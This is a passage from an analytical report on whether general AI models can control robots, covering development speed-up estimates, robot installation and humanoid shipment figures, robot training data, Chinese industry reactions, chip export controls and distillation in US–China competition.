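Much of the difficulty, and probably much of the profit, lies outside the model. Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take "an entire company". O'Shei argues that a language model can spread overnight, but robots wear out, their sensors drift, and one bad grasp can stop a conveyor. He expects the lasting advantage to go to companies that can monitor, repair and restart their machines cheaply. Skild's cofounder Abhinav Gupta also thinks robots will spread one deployment at a time. If they are right, the companies with the most robots at work may be ones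 few people associate with AI.

### Help from general models that never touch a robot

If general models remain too slow or too clumsy to control robots directly, a company with the best general model could still get ahead in robotics by using it to write control software, build simulations and analyse failures. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, which could speed up the field considerably. Google did something similar for the Mercedes trial, where Gemini 4 Argon helped to build simulations and study failed attempts.

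How much this helps depends on how much of the work it covers. If p is the share of development time that a general model can speed up, and it makes that share k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose a robotics team spends 40% of its time on programming, simulation and analysis, and the rest on collecting recordings, repairing hardware and testing real robots. A model that did the first part ten times faster would make the whole project 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times as fast. Even if that part took no time at all, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other work would take as long as before. If better simulations replaced most of the recording and testing, so that programming, simulation and analysis took up 80% of the team's time, the same tenfold improvement would make the project 3.6 times as fast.

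This help would change the order of companies only if some of them got more of it than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell most of the tools they use themselves, and if Figure and Skild can use them too, everyone speeds up. A general-model company gains an advantage if it has a robotics programme and either has a better model in-house than it sells or can afford to run its model far more than its customers can. Google clearly has such a programme. OpenAI has kept its robotics researchers and hardware staff, so it could benefit as well. Anthropic would mostly be helping other companies build better robots.

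## What the answer means for the United States and China

The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the strongest general models. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, and China's factories install more industrial robots than all other countries combined. If general models can run robots, each country has something the other needs, and it isn't obvious whether the models or the robots are harder to replace.

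### Who makes and installs the robots

China accounted for 59% of the industrial robots that factories installed worldwide in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
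| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, partly because it has far more factory workers. In an earlier comparison, IFR ranked the United States eighth in robots per worker, ahead of China. China had 166 robots for every 10,000 workers, while South Korea had 1,220.

China also doesn't make all the robots it installs. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of them in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% a year earlier. Foreign companies supplied the other 45%, about 159,000 robots, which is four times as many as American factories installed from all sources. Installations of robots from foreign suppliers grew 27%, compared with 15% for domestic suppliers, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

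China's lead in humanoid robots is clearer, although shipment counts for the first half of 2026 differ. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) takes its figure from the research firm IDC, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
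| IDC | Over 19,000 from China, 77.9% of the world total |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese body | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |

Another estimate, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), puts China's share above 97%. China leads by a wide margin in every estimate, and some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid, since Counterpoint includes Galbot, which makes two-armed robots on wheels. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that AgiBot had 43% of the shipments Counterpoint counted and Unitree 31%, and that the top five makers, all Chinese, together had 86%.

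Few of these machines do factory work. More than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and that most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

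Dependence on foreign parts is harder to measure, because these figures cover finished robots and not the gearboxes, motors and sensors inside them. Robots made in either country may contain parts from the other, such as Chinese joints or American processors. OpenAI was presumably unsure how much it could buy in the United States when it asked American manufacturers in January to offer motors and gearboxes.

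### An American lead that extends to physical work

If GPT-6 Astra's skill with robot arms comes from its general ability rather than from robot training, then improvements that American laboratories make in reasoning or computer use would also improve robots, including those already installed in factories. China has more robots, but it would need American software to benefit from these improvements. The American developers could sell access to everyone, or keep their best models for customers at home and in allied countries.

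Capable robots would be worth more in a country with high wages, because each hour of work they take over saves more money. The International Federation of Robotics expects new factories in high-wage countries to increase demand for automation. If a general model could handle varied work, companies might be able to profitably make some goods in the United States that they now make abroad.

Chinese researchers already use Astra to train robot control policies as well as to move arms. Zhu Wentao, an assistant professor in Ningbo, told 徐 that a student gave Astra a single instruction and left it to work in a simulator. In a day and a half, it trained a policy that spun a pen in a robot hand. An American general model can therefore contribute to Chinese robotics even when the finished robot runs a small specialised model.

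This argument holds only if the American lead lasts and is large enough that the next-best model isn't good enough. A small difference in reliability can matter a lot in long tasks, where one failed step can spoil the rest. But the cheaper model may be good enough for putting single objects in boxes.

### Intelligence for rent

The same technical success could favour China. If anyone can rent a good robot controller, the controller gives no country an advantage. The advantage would instead come from having many cheap, reliable machines to connect it to.

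Peng Zhihui, a cofounder of AgiBot, thinks good robot bodies will become more important whether or not general models' abilities carry over to robots. According to DoNews' *具身大脑行业迎来“终极反派”* (2026), he argues that if general models can do everything, companies will compete to put them into machines at the lowest cost and with the fewest defects, and that if they can't, specialised models will need data from robots at work.

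A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let v be the value that a general model adds each year to one newly installed robot, and f the share of that value that American developers collect in fees from Chinese users. If v is the same in both countries, the 2025 installations give

American gain = v × (38,500 + 354,000 × f)

Chinese gain = v × 354,000 × (1 − f)

The two gains are equal when f is about 0.45, meaning the developers keep 45 cents of every dollar their models add in Chinese factories. If each American robot gained twice as much because of higher wages, the figure would still be 39 cents. Competition between several good models would probably push fees well below that. The calculation treats all robots as equally able to use a general model, which overstates China's gain because many industrial arms repeat one programmed movement and would gain little.

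Cheap models can also replace expensive ones in narrow jobs. Nvidia's Flora, a further-trained open model, labels robot video for an estimated $0.72 per hour of footage. 徐 reports that Astra costs about $88.50 at its highest reasoning setting and gets a slightly lower quality score. Nvidia calculated the two costs differently, but the gap is about a hundredfold, so Flora would still be cheaper even if the estimates were well off. Nvidia allows only research use of Flora.

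Peng sells robot bodies, and his argument shows that they are necessary but doesn't show that making them is profitable. If many Chinese companies make similar robots, competition will lower prices and some of the companies will fail. China could still gain a great deal, because its factories would get cheap robots even if the companies that built them earned little.

The tests of general models also provide only limited evidence about humanoids, because most of the successes came from robot arms on tables. China is less dominant in industrial arms than in humanoids. Foreign suppliers still provide 45% of the industrial robots that Chinese factories install.

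### If robot data decide the matter

The general ability of language models might not carry over to tasks that need precise contact, such as fitting parts together or turning an object in the fingers. Robots would then need recordings of robots doing those tasks. China has more robots to record than the United States, and its government wants to use them. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, and that its factories already have about 2 million robots.

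China also has state-backed centres for collecting robot data. Leju, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has machines in data-collection centres around the country, according to 杨. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026) describes how robot makers have built their own facilities, where operators repeatedly guide humanoids through jobs such as folding clothes and opening doors.

The amount they would have to collect is enormous. Huxiu reports a common estimate in the industry that a robot model comparable to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the original ChatGPT, would need about 100 million hours of data. Companies have cleaned only around a million hours so far. A fleet of robots produces

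usable hours a year = number of robots × hours recorded by each × usable share

If all 650 of Leju's robots recorded for 2,000 hours a year and half of that was usable, they would produce 650,000 usable hours a year and take about 150 years to reach 100 million. A fleet of 100,000 robots could record that much in one year, but that is more than twice the number of humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Collection centres alone are unlikely to be enough. Robots would have to record while they did ordinary jobs, which favours the country that finds useful work for them first. The 2 million industrial robots help less than their number suggests, because a million recordings of the same weld contain little more information than a few do.

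American companies can also buy data. The bank Nomura estimates that OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of it in roughly a year, or about 70% of the American market's supply, according to Huxiu. That would be 15 times what those 650 robots could record in a year, though the purchases may include video of people as well as robot recordings.

Before Astra's release, first-person film of people at work had a list price of 300 yuan (about $44) an hour, and some buyers paid a fraction of that. At the list price, 100 million hours would cost $4.4 billion, less than half of OpenAI's reported operating loss in one quarter. China's advantage would then depend on whether its companies could collect data that nobody could buy elsewhere. Recordings of force and touch from a particular production line are a good candidate, unlike first-person film.

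### How China's robotics industry reacted

Unitree's alliance with DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of language models, predates Astra. A stock exchange filing of 6 August 2026, four weeks before Astra's release, shows that DeepSeek invested 140.8 million yuan (about $20.8 million) in Unitree's share offering. DeepSeek received 2.31% of the shares on offer and must hold them for three years, according to China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics prices Shanghai IPO as RMB 61 BN* (2026). Since Unitree offered only a tenth of the company, DeepSeek's stake in it is about 0.23%.

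The agreement that came with the shares matters more than the stake. Unitree and DeepSeek will develop AI models for humanoids together. Unitree will give DeepSeek priority when it buys model training, and DeepSeek will give Unitree priority when it buys robots. 凤凰网 cites Reuters as observing that DeepSeek is strong in language models but not in systems that combine text with vision. That gap is serious for a company that wants to control a robot arm from camera images, but Unitree's robots can supply some of the missing data.

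After September, large AI companies moved further into robotics. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, advertised dozens of robotics jobs in Seed, its AI model team. DeepSeek reportedly agreed to lead an investment of tens of millions of dollars in Winverse AI, a robot-model start-up founded by the former Tencent scientist Hu Han. If that report is right, DeepSeek still thought specialised robot models could have a future, despite Astra's success.

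Robotics companies also began building on Astra. The humanoid maker EngineAI had built a harness around it by late November, according to *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (胡, 2026). At a contest in Shenzhen, X Square Robot supplied robots and its own model, and let teams use Astra or another general model for the layer above that model.

Shares in Unitree, the best-known maker of robot bodies, rose more than 70% in the last two weeks of October. The company was briefly worth almost 300 billion yuan, compared with 61 billion at its August offering. Huxiu considers Astra an important reason for the rise, but Unitree also had good results to report at about that time. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, puts the rise in Unitree's third-quarter revenue at 70%. At its peak, the company was worth about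 120 times its annualized revenue for the first nine months, so buyers were paying mostly for expected growth.

Start-ups that make only robot "brains" are in a weaker position. An industry insider told 徐 that their valuations had assumed general models could not easily take over robotics. Such a valuation can fall sharply before anyone knows whether the assumption is wrong. Suppose a start-up would be worth 10 billion yuan if robots needed specialised models and 1 billion if they didn't. If investors lower the probability of the first case from 90% to 60%, the start-up's expected value falls about 30%, from 9.1 billion to 6.4 billion yuan.

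Funding weakened, but Astra may not be the main cause. 徐 says investors had become more cautious before Astra's effects spread, because regulators were scrutinising humanoid listings more closely and sales had not kept up with valuations. In November, 胡's outlet Yicai reported that several leading venture funds had made far fewer robotics investments since October.

People in the industry disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. One investor told Huxiu that a company with fewer than 1,000 AI processors would struggle to survive against the makers of general models. Wang Hao, the chief technology officer of X Square, sees three camps: companies that have surrendered to general models, large AI companies that expect enough data to solve the problem quickly, and companies like his own that are preparing for a long fight. Practitioners who spoke to Song thought general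 models were helpful but still far from replacing specialised ones. Wang has a stake in that view because his company depends on it being right, whereas an investor can move money elsewhere.

### Access, chips and copying

By late November, Chinese companies were evidently able to use Astra. Their access depends on OpenAI's terms and American policy, and a production line that relied on Astra could stop overnight if either changed. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to keep a weaker model of their own in reserve and to design systems, like X Square's, that let them replace the general model.

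Cutting off China's access to American models would weaken the argument that it can simply rent them. American developers would also lose their Chinese customers to Chinese rivals. With the same installation figures as before, China's total gain would equal America's if a Chinese model added 11% as much value to each robot as an American one. But value may not fall in proportion to ability. For example, a robot that drops one part in five can be worthless on a line that stops whenever a part falls.

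Chinese general models are still behind. In the RoboDojo trials by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Flash scored far below Astra but slightly above OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, so a large gap can open or close within a model generation or two. Leet and colleagues estimated that the best score in their real-arm trials doubled every 54 days. At that pace, a developer six months behind would have about a tenth of the leader's score. The gap would narrow once the leader approached the maximum score, but only on the tasks in that test.

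American chip controls could leave Chinese developers further behind. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

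Chip controls should matter most for robotics if the general ability of large language models carries over to robots without robot training, because the best robot controllers will then be among the largest models. If robot performance depends mainly on robot data, the controls will give the United States less of an advantage, because specialised robot models need far less computing.

They could still slow China's robots down, since some companies want to run even specialised models in data centres. Jin Ge, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told Huxiu that Nvidia's Thor, a leading onboard chip for robots, takes over 100 milliseconds to process one image. The A100, a data-centre chip that is several years older, takes just over 40.

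Distillation offers a way around some of these limits. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

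Robot control may be especially easy to copy, because the model has to send its movements as plain numbers and the robot's owner already has the camera images that go with them. Google used 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2. Collecting that many successful examples would cost about $730,000 at the $5.60 per completed task in Toloka's trial. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, but a customer who is collecting training data may look much like one who is just using a robot.

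A small model distilled from recordings of Astra's movements might learn to put blocks in bowls, but it would not learn to fit puzzle pieces, because Astra rarely succeeds at that. It would probably also lack the reasoning that lets Astra handle situations missing from the recordings. Distillation therefore threatens American revenue from routine tasks more than it threatens the American lead in new abilities.

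### American access to Chinese machines

American laboratories depend on Chinese robots too. Anthropic tested Claude on a Unitree robot dog and a drone from the Chinese maker DJI, according to 虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Huh and colleagues used a Unitree humanoid to explore a kitchen with Astra. If the United States banned such machines, or China stopped exporting them or their parts, American researchers would have to find replacements that might cost more and take longer to arrive.

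Replacements are coming, at least for research. Nvidia and the German company Agile Robots plan to release a reference robot in early 2027, and OpenAI expects to choose its parts suppliers that year. Mass-producing robots is harder. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September, told Global Times that a working prototype and a reliable supply chain are "entirely separate challenges". AgiBot has an interest in promoting that view, but few companies have as much experience mass-producing humanoids.

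Cheaper robots are a bigger advantage when the model costs less to use. Suppose a Chinese robot costs $20,000 and an American one $60,000, and each lasts 10,000 hours and completes 20 tasks an hour. The Chinese robot then adds 10 cents to the cost of each task, and the American one adds 30 cents. That difference hardly matters while Astra costs about $5 per attempt, as it did in Toloka's trial. If Astra's fee fell to one cent, each task would cost almost three times as much with the American robot, and China's cheaper machines would be a large advantage.
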